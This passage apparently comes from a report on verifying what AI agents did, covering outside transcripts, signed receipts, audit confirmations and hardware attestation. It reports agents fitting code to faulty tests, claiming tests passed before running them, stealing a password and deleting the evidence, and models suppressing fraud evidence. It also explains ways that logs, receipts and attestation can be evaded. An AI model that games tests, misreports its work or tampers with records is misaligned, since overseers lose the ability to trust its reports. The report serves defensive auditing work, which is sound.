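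Ghosh first demonstrated the difference with scripted agents, which followed fixed instructions without a language model. Six of them cheated. One faked a test log, and another read a forbidden password file and tried to send out its contents. A judge that read the agent's report, test logs and code changes missed four of the six. A judge that read a transcript stored where the agent could edit it missed one. That agent had stolen the password and then deleted the evidence from the transcript. A judge that read a transcript kept outside the container missed none.

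The signed log also caught all six, so signing didn't improve detection. Signing instead protects the record from later edits, which someone in the laboratory could make to an unsigned transcript unnoticed. When Ghosh deleted the entries about the theft from the signed log, verification failed. This demonstration used simple keyword searches as judges, so it illustrates how the deception works but doesn't measure how often real judges miss it.

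Results with real agents were more mixed. Ghosh gave three Claude models programming tasks whose tests no correct program could pass, so any pass was a cheat. The agents cheated 55 times in the main study, always by writing code to fit the faulty test. Fixed rules applied to the outside record caught only 27 of the 55. A language model caught all 55, even when it read only the agent's final report, because every agent admitted what it had done when asked for a report. Without that request, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never mentioned the cheating in any of their 52 cheats.

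For these agents, a direct question therefore worked better than a mechanical search of the record. But the record contained events that the final files didn't. In three runs, Sonnet changed the impossible test so it would pass, ran it, and restored the original in its next step. In five of a later set of 40 runs, the agent began by reporting that the tests had passed, though it hadn't run any yet. It corrected all five reports before it finished, so only the log of calls showed the earlier claims.

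Ghosh concludes that a judge is still needed and should read the outside record. That is compatible with the poor results in *Hearsay*. A language model can recognise a cheat in code that a fixed rule would miss, but it can't reliably tell whether the record it is given is complete. A checker can first compare the two records and then give the judge the verified one.

### Whether agents tamper with their records

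In the same 40 runs, Sonnet could edit the transcript that the judges would read, but it never did. With no cases in 40 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends up to 8.8%. The instructions in half of the runs named the transcript file and stated that a reviewer would read it, but no command in any run mentioned the file's folder. Ghosh therefore thinks the model never looked for the opportunity, which is weaker evidence of restraint than finding the file and leaving it alone would be.

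A 2026 preprint by Qin, Schmotz and colleagues, by contrast, found that most of the agents it tested altered logs they could write to. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau and Fung, 2026) tested 16 models in a constructed scenario, and most chose to suppress evidence of fraud and harm to protect a company's profits. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) also reports that agents involved in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts.

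These studies used different models and gave them different reasons to tamper, so the results don't conflict. A checker can infer little from a low tampering rate in one setting about another where the agent has more to hide. Storing the transcript where the agent can't alter it takes little effort, and the checker then doesn't need to estimate the rate.

Telling an agent about a record may also change its behaviour. When Ghosh added the sentence "This session is recorded." to the instructions, Sonnet cheated on 6 of 60 impossible tasks instead of 22. But an instruction that mentioned no observer, and only said not to write code specially to fit the tests, cut the number to 1. So the effect may come partly from reminding the model what the developer wants rather than from the risk of detection.

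In a further test, Ghosh gave Sonnet a second command tool and falsely described it as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks and wrote the code with the other tools each time, so there was no sign that it had moved its cheating to the supposedly private tool.

### Unobserved channels, storage and privacy

An outside record covers only the points where someone placed an observer. In one of Ghosh's runs, the container tried to send two network packets, probably because a program was checking for updates. The operating system's counter recorded the attempt, but the transcript didn't. The *Hearsay* comparison doesn't check the prompts that a harness writes, so it would miss a fabrication there. It also can't check the text of a run's final tool output, which never returns to the model. One of its two misses was a final output in which the script had changed "FAILED" to "PASSED". The exit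 code could have exposed that change, but not changes to the rest of the output.

An agent that escapes its container may reach unmonitored systems. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a classification of ways AI test results can mislead, notes that a trace recorded inside a boundary can't show that the boundary held. A checker who needs to know whether an agent escaped should therefore monitor the boundary itself.

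In the runs with GPT-5.5, the ledger needed about 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, but the version the team built used 2.78 times as much. Some harnesses rewrite their whole record at every step, and the team kept each rewrite. Relaying a call through the proxy added about a millisecond.

Replay takes more storage and computation. An accountable virtual machine's log grew by 148 megabytes per hour of gameplay, and the auditor had to run the game again. Haeberlen and colleagues let an auditor check only selected segments, each starting from a saved copy of the machine's state. But a fault in an unchecked segment could permanently change the machine's state, and later segments would then replay correctly from a saved copy of the corrupted state.

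Privacy is harder to reconcile with completeness. A record of everything an agent exchanged with its model may include customers' messages, private files and passwords. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* therefore recommends selective logging and restricted access. Restricting access hardly hinders a checker who is allowed in, but selective logging leaves gaps where an agent could act unobserved. Accountable virtual machines reduce the conflict by separating activities. The players run the game inside the virtual machine and keep their browsers and banking software outside it, so an audit of the game reveals nothing about either.

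A ledger could also store hashes instead of messages. The checker could hash each item in the harness's record and look for a match in the ledger, which would still expose additions and changes. A hash with no matching item would show that the harness had omitted a message, but the checker could not recover the message's contents from the ledger.

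## Receipts and confirmations from the other party to a transaction

The other party to a transaction often has a record that the operator can't edit. When an AI agent tells a bank to pay a supplier €500, the bank knows what instruction it received and what it did in response. If the bank signs a receipt, the checker can compare the receipt with the agent's report of the payment.

Developers have proposed many schemes that issue signed receipts for agents' actions. In most of them, the agent or its operator's software signs the receipt, rather than the other party to the transaction, such as a bank. Anyone checking a receipt therefore first needs to know who holds the signing key.

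### Who holds the signing key

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system in which the agent's harness, which Basu calls the runtime, signs the receipts. Suppose a user asks how many emails Alice has sent. The runtime searches the mailbox and stores a receipt with the tool's name, hashes of the request and the result, the number of emails found and the time. It adds a message authentication code made with a key that the model never sees. If the model then reports five emails and the receipt shows three, comparing the two numbers exposes the mistake.

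Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 invented agent responses, two thirds of which contained a planted falsehood. NabaOS caught 91% of the falsehoods and wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses. The 91% may be slightly too high, because the six types of falsehood were equally common and their separate detection rates average 87%. A correct response is therefore about 7 to 11 times as likely to pass as a false one.

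That is good evidence about a careless model, but the operator's software holds the key, so the operator could issue a receipt for a search that never happened. The published formula for the authentication code also omits the number of results, although Basu states that changing this number would invalidate the receipt. Someone able to edit stored receipts could apparently change three emails to five, and a checker would need the original search result to notice.

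*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the key into a separate proxy that relays every message between the agent and its tools. The proxy signs a receipt for one of four outcomes: the tool succeeded, the tool reported an error, the server rejected the request before running the tool, or the server crashed partway through. Maxwell tried ten calls of each type, and all 40 receipts verified. A hijacked agent can't forge these receipts unless it can read the proxy's key. But the operator runs the proxy, and the agent must have no way to bypass it, such as direct command-line access. A crash also leaves the result unknown, because the proxy would sign the same kind of receipt whether the bank's server failed just before or just after sending the €500.

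*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) describes a local service that signs a receipt for each action. Gupta argues that an agent therefore cannot perform an operation undetected, but this holds only if every action goes through the service and the operator does not tamper with the service. *CATP* (2026) is more cautious about its signed receipts for decisions to allow or refuse an agent's actions. It states that the receipts cannot independently prove that the host machine was honest or in what order it acted, and that they do not cover logs the operator never discloses.

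*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) compares seven other schemes. In the Agent Passport System, the agent signs its own action receipts. In Agent Receipts, the platform that runs the agent signs them. Pipelock and AgentROA use a proxy or gateway in the operator's infrastructure. In Signet, the server that the agent calls signs its response with its own key. Figuera's comparison table lists Signet as having no receiver signature, which doesn't fit that description.

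| Who signs | Examples | What the signer could falsify | Who cannot forge the receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Agent Passport System | Any of its own actions | People without the agent's key |
| The agent's runtime or platform | NabaOS, Agent Receipts | Any action by the agent | The language model |
| A proxy or gateway run by the operator | Maxwell's proxy, Pipelock, AgentROA | Any action by the agent | The agent and its tools |
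| The service that received the request | Sello, Signet | Its own dealings with the agent | The agent and its operator |

A signature by the audited party still has some value, because it commits that party to one account. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations whose agents deal with one another each sign a record of what their own agents did. If a supplier's record lists a delivery and the customer's lists none, at least one of them has signed a wrong or incomplete record, and neither can later deny having signed it.

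### How Sello works

In Sello, which Figuera designed, the service that receives a request signs the receipt. The design assumes that an adversary may control both the agent and all of its operator's infrastructure. The owner, for whom the agent acts, wants to learn what the agent did without relying on either.

1. An issuer gives the agent an authorization token, the credential it presents to services. The token contains the owner's public encryption key, and the issuer signs the whole token. If the agent substitutes a different key, the issuer's signature no longer verifies.
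2. The agent calls a service, such as the bank, and presents the token. The bank verifies the issuer's signature, then carries out or refuses the request.
3. The bank writes a receipt that contains the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result (success, error or denied) and the time.
4. The bank encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key, so that only the owner can read it. It then signs the encrypted package with its own private key.
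5. The bank submits the package to a public log with witnesses, and the log returns an inclusion proof.
6. The owner hashes her copy of the token and asks the log for every entry labelled with that hash. For each entry, she checks the log's proof, finds the bank's public key in a registry, verifies the bank's signature and decrypts the receipt.

The encryption makes it reasonable to put the receipts in a public log. Other readers can see which service signed an entry and the hash of the token, but not what the agent did.

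A Sello receipt contains a hash of the request, so the owner may not learn much from the receipt alone. If the agent sent the €500 to the wrong supplier, the supplier's name would be in the request, which the owner has to get from somewhere else. A service can include further details in an optional field, but without them the receipt can have the same weakness as a log that shows an email was sent but not who received it.

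A thief who steals the bank's signing key can write any date on a forged receipt, so Sello relies on the time the log added the receipt. Once the registry lists the key as revoked, the owner rejects every receipt logged at or after the revocation time. Forgeries logged after the theft but before the revocation time still pass. The owner must also trust the registry's maintainer to match keys with the right services. Figuera describes the current registry, a signed file, as a placeholder.

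Sello has a reference implementation but no deployment, and Figuera puts its adoption in 2026 at zero. The only measurements come from a laptop, where creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took about 0.28. Each receipt was 467 bytes, and an owner could verify 100,000 in about 32 seconds. The tests used a simulated log on the same laptop instead of a public one, so the results show that the cryptography takes little compute but don't measure network delays or how real services would behave.

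### Missing receipts and colluding services

If the agent acts through a service that doesn't issue receipts, the log won't record those actions. An owner who finds an empty log can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted only through such services. An operator could also give the agent a second token that the owner has never seen. Services would issue receipts for it, but the owner couldn't find them because she needs the token's hash to search the log.

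Figuera sketches a partial remedy in which the token lists several services that must issue receipts at regular intervals, whether or not the agent has called them. A missing receipt would then be evidence of interference. But the operator might block this traffic, and the receipts would not show the agent's dealings with other services.

The owner may also miss receipts that exist. A log's operator could return ten receipts when there are twenty, and all ten would pass every check. The owner can download the whole log and search it herself, but this takes a lot of resources. Alternatively, services can submit each receipt to several logs, or the operator can sign a statement that the log's answer is complete. The first version of Sello doesn't guarantee completeness in any of these ways.

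A dishonest service could sign a receipt for a payment it never made. Sello assumes that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest, and Figuera suggests checking for receipts from everyone who should have been involved. A genuine purchase, for example, might leave one receipt from the shop and another from the bank. This check works only for actions that involve several services, and many involve just one.

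Services also have little reason to issue receipts, because doing so takes work and gives customers signed evidence they could use against the service. Figuera thinks services might adopt receipts if the law requires them, if customers will pay more for them, or if payment systems pay only services that issue them.

The EU AI Act, which Figuera cites, requires high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging and requires the organisations that deploy them to keep logs for six months. These duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest, according to Zhao and colleagues. They also apply to the AI system and the organisation that uses it, so they don't directly oblige a bank to sign anything. Linking receipts to payment seems more promising, because it would give the service a reason to issue them.

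### External confirmations in a financial audit

Financial auditors use the same mechanism when they ask a company's bank how much the company has on deposit. International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 505 calls a third party's direct written response to the auditor an external confirmation. National bodies issue their own versions, such as Australia's *Auditing Standard ASA 505 External Confirmations* (AUASB, 2021), which conforms with the international text.

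The central requirement is that the auditor keeps control of the request. According to AUASB, she decides what to ask and whom, makes sure the request is correctly addressed, includes instructions to reply directly to her, and sends it herself. If the company's finance director forwarded the letter and collected the reply, he could change either one.

The UK version, FRC's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023), adds practical advice for each stage:

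- Before sending a request, the auditor should test whether some or all of the addresses are valid.
- If a reply arrives by email, she can telephone the bank to ask whether it sent the message. If a reply reaches her through the company, she can ask the bank to write to her directly.
- If she states the balance in her request, the bank may agree without looking it up. She can leave the amount blank and ask the bank to fill it in, although fewer banks may reply because this takes more effort.
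- She may not treat silence as agreement. The UK version bans requests that ask for a reply only if the recipient disagrees.
- An unusually high number of replies can be a warning of fraud, as can an unusually low one.

The company can still obstruct confirmation. Some banks reply only if their customer authorises it, and managers may refuse to let the auditor send a request. According to ICAEW's *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, the auditor must then ask for the reasons, look for evidence that they are valid, reconsider the risk of fraud and try to get the evidence another way. If she finds the refusal unreasonable, she must report it to those who oversee the company's management and consider how it affects her audit opinion.

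If the auditor follows these rules, she gets a record that the company didn't write and couldn't alter on the way to her. But a document hosted by IAS Plus, from a revision of ISA 505 that began in December 2005, notes that recent experience had shown confirmations to be less reliable than expected.

### Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company listed in the DAX, Germany's main share index. On 18 June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion was missing from trust accounts in Asia, and it collapsed a week later. According to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*, all the financial documents for these accounts were forged, and about 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion.

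Prosecutors in Munich accuse Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, and others of inventing billions in revenue, mostly from partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines. Braun denies this and says that the business was real and that others diverted the proceeds. finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) reports that in September 2026, before any verdict, the presiding judge said the court had found no indication that the partner business existed.

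A separate case in Singapore shows how some of the false confirmations came about. Between March 2016 and April 2018, R. Shanmugaratnam, a director of the accounting firm Citadelle, issued 13 letters to Wirecard, its subsidiaries and its auditors. They stated that Citadelle held more than €1.1 billion in escrow for Wirecard (Singapore Police Force, *Two individuals convicted and sentenced for falsification of accounts*, 2026). This is a different figure from the €1.9 billion missing in 2020.

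The court convicted Shanmugaratnam and James Henry O'Sullivan, a British client of Citadelle who had instigated five of the letters, in September 2025. The Star's *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard* (2026) reports sentences of 10 years for Shanmugaratnam and 6½ years for O'Sullivan. Nobody disputed that Shanmugaratnam knew the letters were false and wrote them at the request of people outside Citadelle, according to Singapore Law Watch's *2 men convicted of falsifying accounts linked to collapsed payments company Wirecard*. The Week's *Indian-origin Singaporean sentenced to 10 yrs in connection with Wirecard AG fraud* (2026) reports that both men had taken instructions from senior Wirecard executives.

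The letters did come from Citadelle, so they would probably have passed the usual checks on a confirmation. If an auditor had telephoned Shanmugaratnam, he would presumably have confirmed that he sent them. If the auditor had left the amount blank, he could have filled in the figure he was told to give. A digital signature would also have verified. Controlling the request and reply protects an auditor from a company that intercepts letters, but not from one that tells the other party what to write.

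A confirmation is normally an admission against interest, because a bank that confirms a deposit acknowledges that it owes the money. Citadelle should therefore have been alarmed at signing a statement that it held more than €1.1 billion. But the prospect of owing money does little to deter a false confirmation if the signer doesn't expect anyone to ask for it. The banks where Citadelle supposedly kept the accounts would have been a better source. They might have needed Citadelle's permission to reply, but its refusal to give permission would have been a useful warning.

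A person can sign a false confirmation through carelessness, without willingly joining a conspiracy. Singapore Police Force's *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence* (2024) concerns Shanmugaratnam's brother, the sole director of Strategic, who went to prison for failing to take reasonable care when he signed letters to Wirecard. O'Sullivan owned Strategic and was also Citadelle's client. An auditor would therefore have been wrong to treat letters from Strategic and Citadelle as independent, even though the companies had different names and directors.

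Sello could fail in a similar way. An operator might set up a service, have it added to the registry, and use it to sign receipts for transactions that never happened. In an audit, the auditor chooses whom to ask for confirmation, but in Sello the agent's calls determine which services issue receipts. An owner should find out who controls each service before counting its receipts as independent evidence.

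### What a genuine receipt leaves open

Even an honest bank can report only what it knows. Suppose it confirms that a company had €2 million on deposit on 31 December. The company may have borrowed the money from another lender the day before and returned it two days later. The auditor can ask the bank about loans and side agreements, but the bank may not know about the other lender's loan.

A bank's receipt is strong evidence that a payment occurred but weak evidence that it was the only one. The FRC similarly warns that connecting directly to a bank's software may show an auditor that a balance is accurate without showing that they have seen every account.

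A checker can detect some omissions if she knows in advance which receipts to expect. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), which covers evaluations of agents in simulated transactions, requires researchers to commit to the full list of assignments before they see any outcomes. Suppose an owner gives her agent 50 invoices to pay and deposits the list with someone else. If she later finds only 47 receipts, she knows three are missing. But she won't discover a 51st payment made through a bank that doesn't issue receipts.

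Sello's receipts don't establish that the agent made the request, because they identify the agent by its token. If someone copied the token and used it to pay €500, the bank would issue the same receipt. The bank also can't tell whether a person approved the payment, unless it receives the approval in a form it can verify. And because it sees only the request, its receipt would be the same whether the agent was running the approved software or a modified version.

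## Attestation by hardware and firmware

If a checker asks a machine for the hash of its program, a modified program can send back the hash of the approved one. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, calls this the "Lying Endpoint" problem, in which malicious software can change what a device does and also stop the device from reporting the change.

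In hardware attestation, a component that the machine's ordinary software can't alter records what the machine loaded and signs the record. This component is a trusted layer inside a machine that the audited party owns, so its value depends on how far the owner can interfere with it. (Simple devices that lack one need other methods, such as a proof of secure erasure.)

### Measured boot

Many computers and routers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with two useful features. It generates private keys that never leave it. It also has a set of registers, called platform configuration registers or PCRs, that software can't simply overwrite. Software can only "extend" a register, which means giving the chip a new measurement to combine with the register's old value. Haab (2025), in *Trusted Platform Module (TPM)*, gives the formula:

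PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

In a measured boot, each stage of the startup hashes the next stage before running it:

1. The machine starts with a small piece of trusted firmware (software built into the hardware). This code hashes the rest of the firmware, extends a register with the hash, and only then runs that firmware.
2. The firmware hashes the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. It extends a register with that hash and runs the bootloader.
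3. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, and the kernel can do the same for each program it launches.
4. Each stage also adds an entry to an ordinary log, naming what it measured and giving the hash.
5. Later, the checker sends a nonce. The chip signs the nonce together with the registers' current values, and the machine returns this signed statement, called a quote, with the log.
6. The checker verifies the signature and the nonce, recomputes the registers from the log, and compares the logged hashes with those of approved software.

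The log needs no separate protection, because any change to it would make the recomputed registers differ from the signed ones. It can be long; strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* lists 136 measurements from the startup of one Ubuntu computer.

The formula is the same as for the hash chain in the payment log. The firm rewrote that log by going back to an early entry and recomputing the rest, which the chip doesn't allow. Restarting the machine resets the registers, but the trusted firmware then starts measuring again.

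The toy hash from the payment log shows what an intruder would have to do. It multiplies the old value by 7, adds the new one and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the approved bootloader's measurement is 30 and the approved kernel's is 12. Starting from 0, the register goes to 30 and then to 22, because 7 × 30 + 12 = 222. An intruder then installs a modified bootloader whose measurement is 31. The firmware records the 31 before the modified bootloader runs, so the intruder's code can't prevent the recording.

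The modified bootloader can lie about everything after that. To hide itself, it needs a false measurement that takes the register from 31 to 22. With the toy hash, 5 works, because 7 × 31 + 5 is also 222. With a real hash function, finding such a value is infeasible. As Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, put it, the extend operation is a one-way hash, so nobody can remove a measurement. (According to an explanation on Stack Exchange, software can reset some registers, so a checker should know which ones her evidence uses.)

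Nothing measures the first piece of firmware to run. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that if the measurement it makes can't be trusted, the whole chain is in question. Manufacturers can protect this code by making it unchangeable or by accepting only signed updates. The chip can't detect a false measurement, because it records whatever it receives. A checker therefore has to trust both the chip and the code that makes the first measurement.

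The chip should also use separate keys for identity and attestation. To prove its identity, a device signs whatever random value the checker sends, so malicious software on the device could submit a fake quote and get it signed. The attestation key prevents this because it signs only quotes that the chip has produced.

### Which roles the audited party may fill

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles in such an exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it in 2023 as RFC 9334. The architecture lets one organisation hold almost any combination of roles, so a company may check its own machines. The last column below lists the further restrictions that an audit needs.

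| Role | What it does | Who may fill it in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The audited party's machine, if the owner can't extract the key or alter the measuring component |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester measures and signs properly | Someone independent, usually the hardware manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the hashes of acceptable software | Possibly the audited party, if the checker can find out what each hash stands for |
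| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the endorsements and reference values | The checker, or someone she trusts |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The checker |

The restriction on endorsers is easy to miss because ordinary practice often ignores it. Birkholz and colleagues note that an organisation may want to run its own endorser to vouch only for devices it owns. This is sensible for a bank that wants to keep laptops it does not own off its network. But if the bank is being audited, it could endorse a key that it keeps in ordinary software, then use that key to sign any measurement it liked.

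An audited party can safely supply the reference values if it also publishes the source code and build instructions. The checker can then build the program herself and see whether she gets the same hash. Without the code and instructions, a match shows only that the machine runs whatever program the audited party chose to list.

The route the evidence takes also affects who chooses when a machine is examined. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester gets a result from the verifier and shows it to relying parties. A company can therefore have its machine examined at a convenient moment and present the result until it expires. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier, which lets the relying party choose when the machine is examined.

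### Trusted execution environments

Measured boot covers a whole machine, including an operating system that the owner's administrators control. A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a much smaller part. It is a processor mode that isolates a program from the rest of the computer and encrypts its memory, so the operating system can't read or change it. The enclave that Custos used to seal logs is one example.

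Early trusted execution environments (TEEs), such as Intel's SGX, protected single programs. Newer ones, including Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and AWS's Nitro Enclaves, protect whole virtual machines, which leaves more room for AI models. When a TEE starts, the hardware measures the software loaded into it and can then sign that measurement together with data supplied by the program inside.

This extra data lets TEEs do more than identify software. If the program generates a key pair and supplies the public key, the checker can encrypt a message that only the measured program can read. If the program supplies a hash of its output, the signature ties the output to the program that produced it.

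### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used both features to test an AI model. A developer may not want to give an auditor its model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. The auditor may not want to show the developer the test questions, because the developer could prepare the model for them. Both may distrust the cloud company whose computers run the test.

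Their design works as follows:

1. A TEE starts from a published software image and creates a key pair. The hardware signs the image's measurement and the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check this attestation. The developer then encrypts the weights with a key that only the TEE can recover, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
3. The program in the TEE decrypts and hashes everything it receives. It runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area from which neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the measurements.
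4. The hardware signs a statement containing the hash of the model, the hash of the test and one overall result. The program publishes this statement in a public log.
5. When the developer later offers the model to users, another TEE loads it and stops if its hash differs from the one in the log. Each reply comes with an attestation linking the model, the user's prompt, the reply and the test result.

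A developer who publishes only a score could have tested a different model or changed the questions. Under this design, either would produce a different hash. The design also catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version of a model.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. The enclave couldn't use a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for AI, and they had to compress the model to 4-bit numbers to fit the enclave's limited memory. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word, and accuracy is the share of correct answers on the general-knowledge test.

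| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, compressed model | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

At these speeds, processing 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues state that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but by their own prices it costs about 48 times as much. The 21.7 ratio matches their price for four ordinary processor cores without an enclave.

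Most of this penalty comes from using ordinary processors. The enclave ran only about 10% slower than the same number of unprotected cores, although it needed a larger machine that cost twice as much per hour. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times on GPUs that support protected computing, but they haven't measured this. A developer could probably afford even the prototype's cost to test each version once, but serving every user this way would be much harder to justify.

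Compression also limits what the audit shows about the full model. The design lets a TEE compress the full model and attest that it did so, and Schnabl and colleagues argue that an audit of the compressed model is then a valid approximation for the full one. In their test, the compressed model in the enclave scored 7.5 percentage points lower than the full model on a GPU. Some of that gap is noise, since the three compressed runs differed by up to 4 points, and the GPU run also used a different context size. The rates of toxic replies were similar, at 2.4% and 2.6%, a difference of one reply in 500 prompts. A user of the full model would need better evidence than this that compression doesn't change its safety.

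Users also have to trust AWS, which makes the protected hardware and runs the machines. If Amazon were the developer, the attestation would come from the audited party. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several companies' hardware, so each reader can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result harder to forge, but one broken TEE would be enough to leak the weights and the questions.

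Users see only a hash of the test, so they have to trust the auditor and the regulator who approved the test to ensure that it measures something useful. The threat model excludes attackers who merely block communication, so the machine's operator might be able to keep a poor result from reaching the public log.

### Changes after the measurement

A measurement describes code as it was when the machine loaded it. Suppose a server boots approved software at 9 a.m. At 10, an intruder exploits a bug and alters the running kernel in memory. At 11, the checker sends a new nonce and gets a valid quote with the register values she expects, because nothing has measured the kernel since 9. Fedorkow and colleagues exclude continuous measurement of running software from their design and describe it as a problem many researchers are still working on.

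Frequent restarts limit how long such an intruder can stay, but they erase the intruder's changes without revealing them. The TEEs in Attestable Audits start afresh for each user session, so one session can't leave anything in memory for the next. An attacker could still exploit a bug within a session. Birkholz and colleagues point out that even with continuous measurement, the machine's state could change immediately after it produced the evidence.

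A program's behaviour can also change while its code stays the same. An AI agent running on measured software may read its instructions, permissions and memory of past tasks from files that nobody measured. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) similarly point out that the credentials cloud systems issue to running programs after attestation show that a trusted process is present, but do not guarantee what the process will do next.

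The measured program can narrow this gap by hashing the data it loads, as Attestable Audits does with the weights. An operator could extend this to an agent's instructions and list of tools, but not to every email and web page the agent will read, because nobody can approve those in advance. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same weights can also produce different outputs from the same input. Attestation could therefore support a claim that the firm's email agent ran an approved program with approved instructions. Showing that the agent got approval for each email in March would still require the gateway's log and the log of grants.

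### Thompson's compiler

A hash identifies a program, but the program may be unsafe. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that even a careful reader of a program's source code can be deceived. A compiler translates source code into the machine code that a computer runs. Compilers are programs too, and programmers often compile a new version of a compiler with an existing one.

Thompson's attack adds two pieces of hidden behaviour to the compiler for C, the language in which most of the Unix operating system was written:

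1. When the compiler translates the Unix login program, it inserts code that accepts a password known to the attacker.
2. When it translates a compiler, it inserts both pieces of hidden behaviour into the new compiler.

The attacker writes these additions into the compiler's source, compiles it once and installs the result. He then deletes the additions from the source. Anyone who later compiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets a compiler with the same hidden behaviour. That compiler produces a login program that accepts the attacker's password, although the additions no longer appear in any source file.

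Attestation wouldn't reveal this. A checker could read the login program's source, find nothing wrong, compile it with the standard compiler and record the hash. The audited machine would run the same machine code and report the same hash. The measurement and signature would be correct, and the attacker could still log in.

Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you didn't totally create yourself, however much you check the source. Taken literally, this would rule out almost all software. A matching hash is still useful because it shows that the machine runs the same program that the checker and others have examined. Schnabl and colleagues publish their image and build scripts for this reason. An attacker would have to hide a flaw in a version that everyone can inspect, and once someone found it, every checker could reject that hash.

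Ordinary faults probably matter more often than hidden compilers. An approved program may later turn out to contain a bug, so the verifier has to keep its list of acceptable hashes up to date. An insider at the software company may alter the code before the company signs the reference values. The hash function may also be too weak. Older TPM 1.2 chips support only SHA-1, and researchers have found ways to make two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Fedorkow and colleagues recommend TPM 2.0, which supports SHA-256.

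### The machine that answered and the machines in use

A company could answer every attestation request from one server running approved software while other servers handle its customers. The evidence would be genuine, but it would not show what software the customer-facing servers were running.

Fedorkow and colleagues address a similar trick, in which a compromised device passes on a quote from a healthy one. In their design, the manufacturer gives each device one certificate for its identity key and another for its attestation key, and both contain the device's serial number. The checker uses the identity key to confirm that she is connected to the device she wants to examine. She then checks that the quote comes from a device with the same serial number.

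This works well for a network operator who knows which routers she bought. A customer of an online service usually doesn't know which of the company's servers should handle her request, so she needs evidence about the connection she is using. In Attestable Audits, the key that protects her prompt comes from inside the attested TEE, so a server without that key couldn't read the prompt.

Such a check protects only the customers who make it. The company could give attested service to anyone whose software checks for it and send everyone else to a different model. If the standard app refused to connect to unattested servers, the company would have much less opportunity to treat its customers differently. Otsuka and colleagues add that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies of it at once, so an attestation from one machine can't show that every copy runs under the approved safeguards.

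This problem also arises within a single large machine. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a router with several slots, each running its own software. The router can be trusted only if every slot can, so a main slot collects evidence from the others and passes it on. Verifying an AI server with several processors likewise requires evidence from each one.

### Trust in the manufacturer

The checker accepts a chip's signature because the manufacturer has certified the chip's key. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the process of installing or certifying keys can forge evidence. A dishonest manufacturer could also forge evidence by certifying a key that exists only in ordinary software and using it to sign any measurement. A government that distrusted another country's AI developers might therefore be unwilling to rely on chips from a company under that country's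 control.

Manufacturers can also make mistakes. In February 2025, Google found a weakness in how AMD processors check signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control the processor, according to a timeline on the site Unmitigated Risk. The weakness let someone load malicious microcode on a machine using AMD's SEV-SNP. Thompson had warned four decades earlier that a well-installed bug in microcode would be almost impossible to detect.

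### Owners with physical access

The most serious problem for audits is that owners can open their own machines. In 2025, several groups of researchers showed that people with physical access could defeat the protection of widely used TEEs. According to SecurityWeek, the last of these attacks, TEE.fail, published in October, works on the newest systems from Intel and AMD. It also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on those systems.

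Researchers obtained secrets that attestation depends on. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum, reports that they forged an Intel attestation that contained nonsensical measurements but still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. An owner who can do this can pass verification without running the approved software.

Intel and AMD didn't dispute the findings, but both regard such attacks as outside what their products are designed to prevent. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change the company's earlier position on such physical attacks. The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reports that AMD has no plans to provide a fix. It adds that there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research, and that software countermeasures were possible but likely to be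 expensive.

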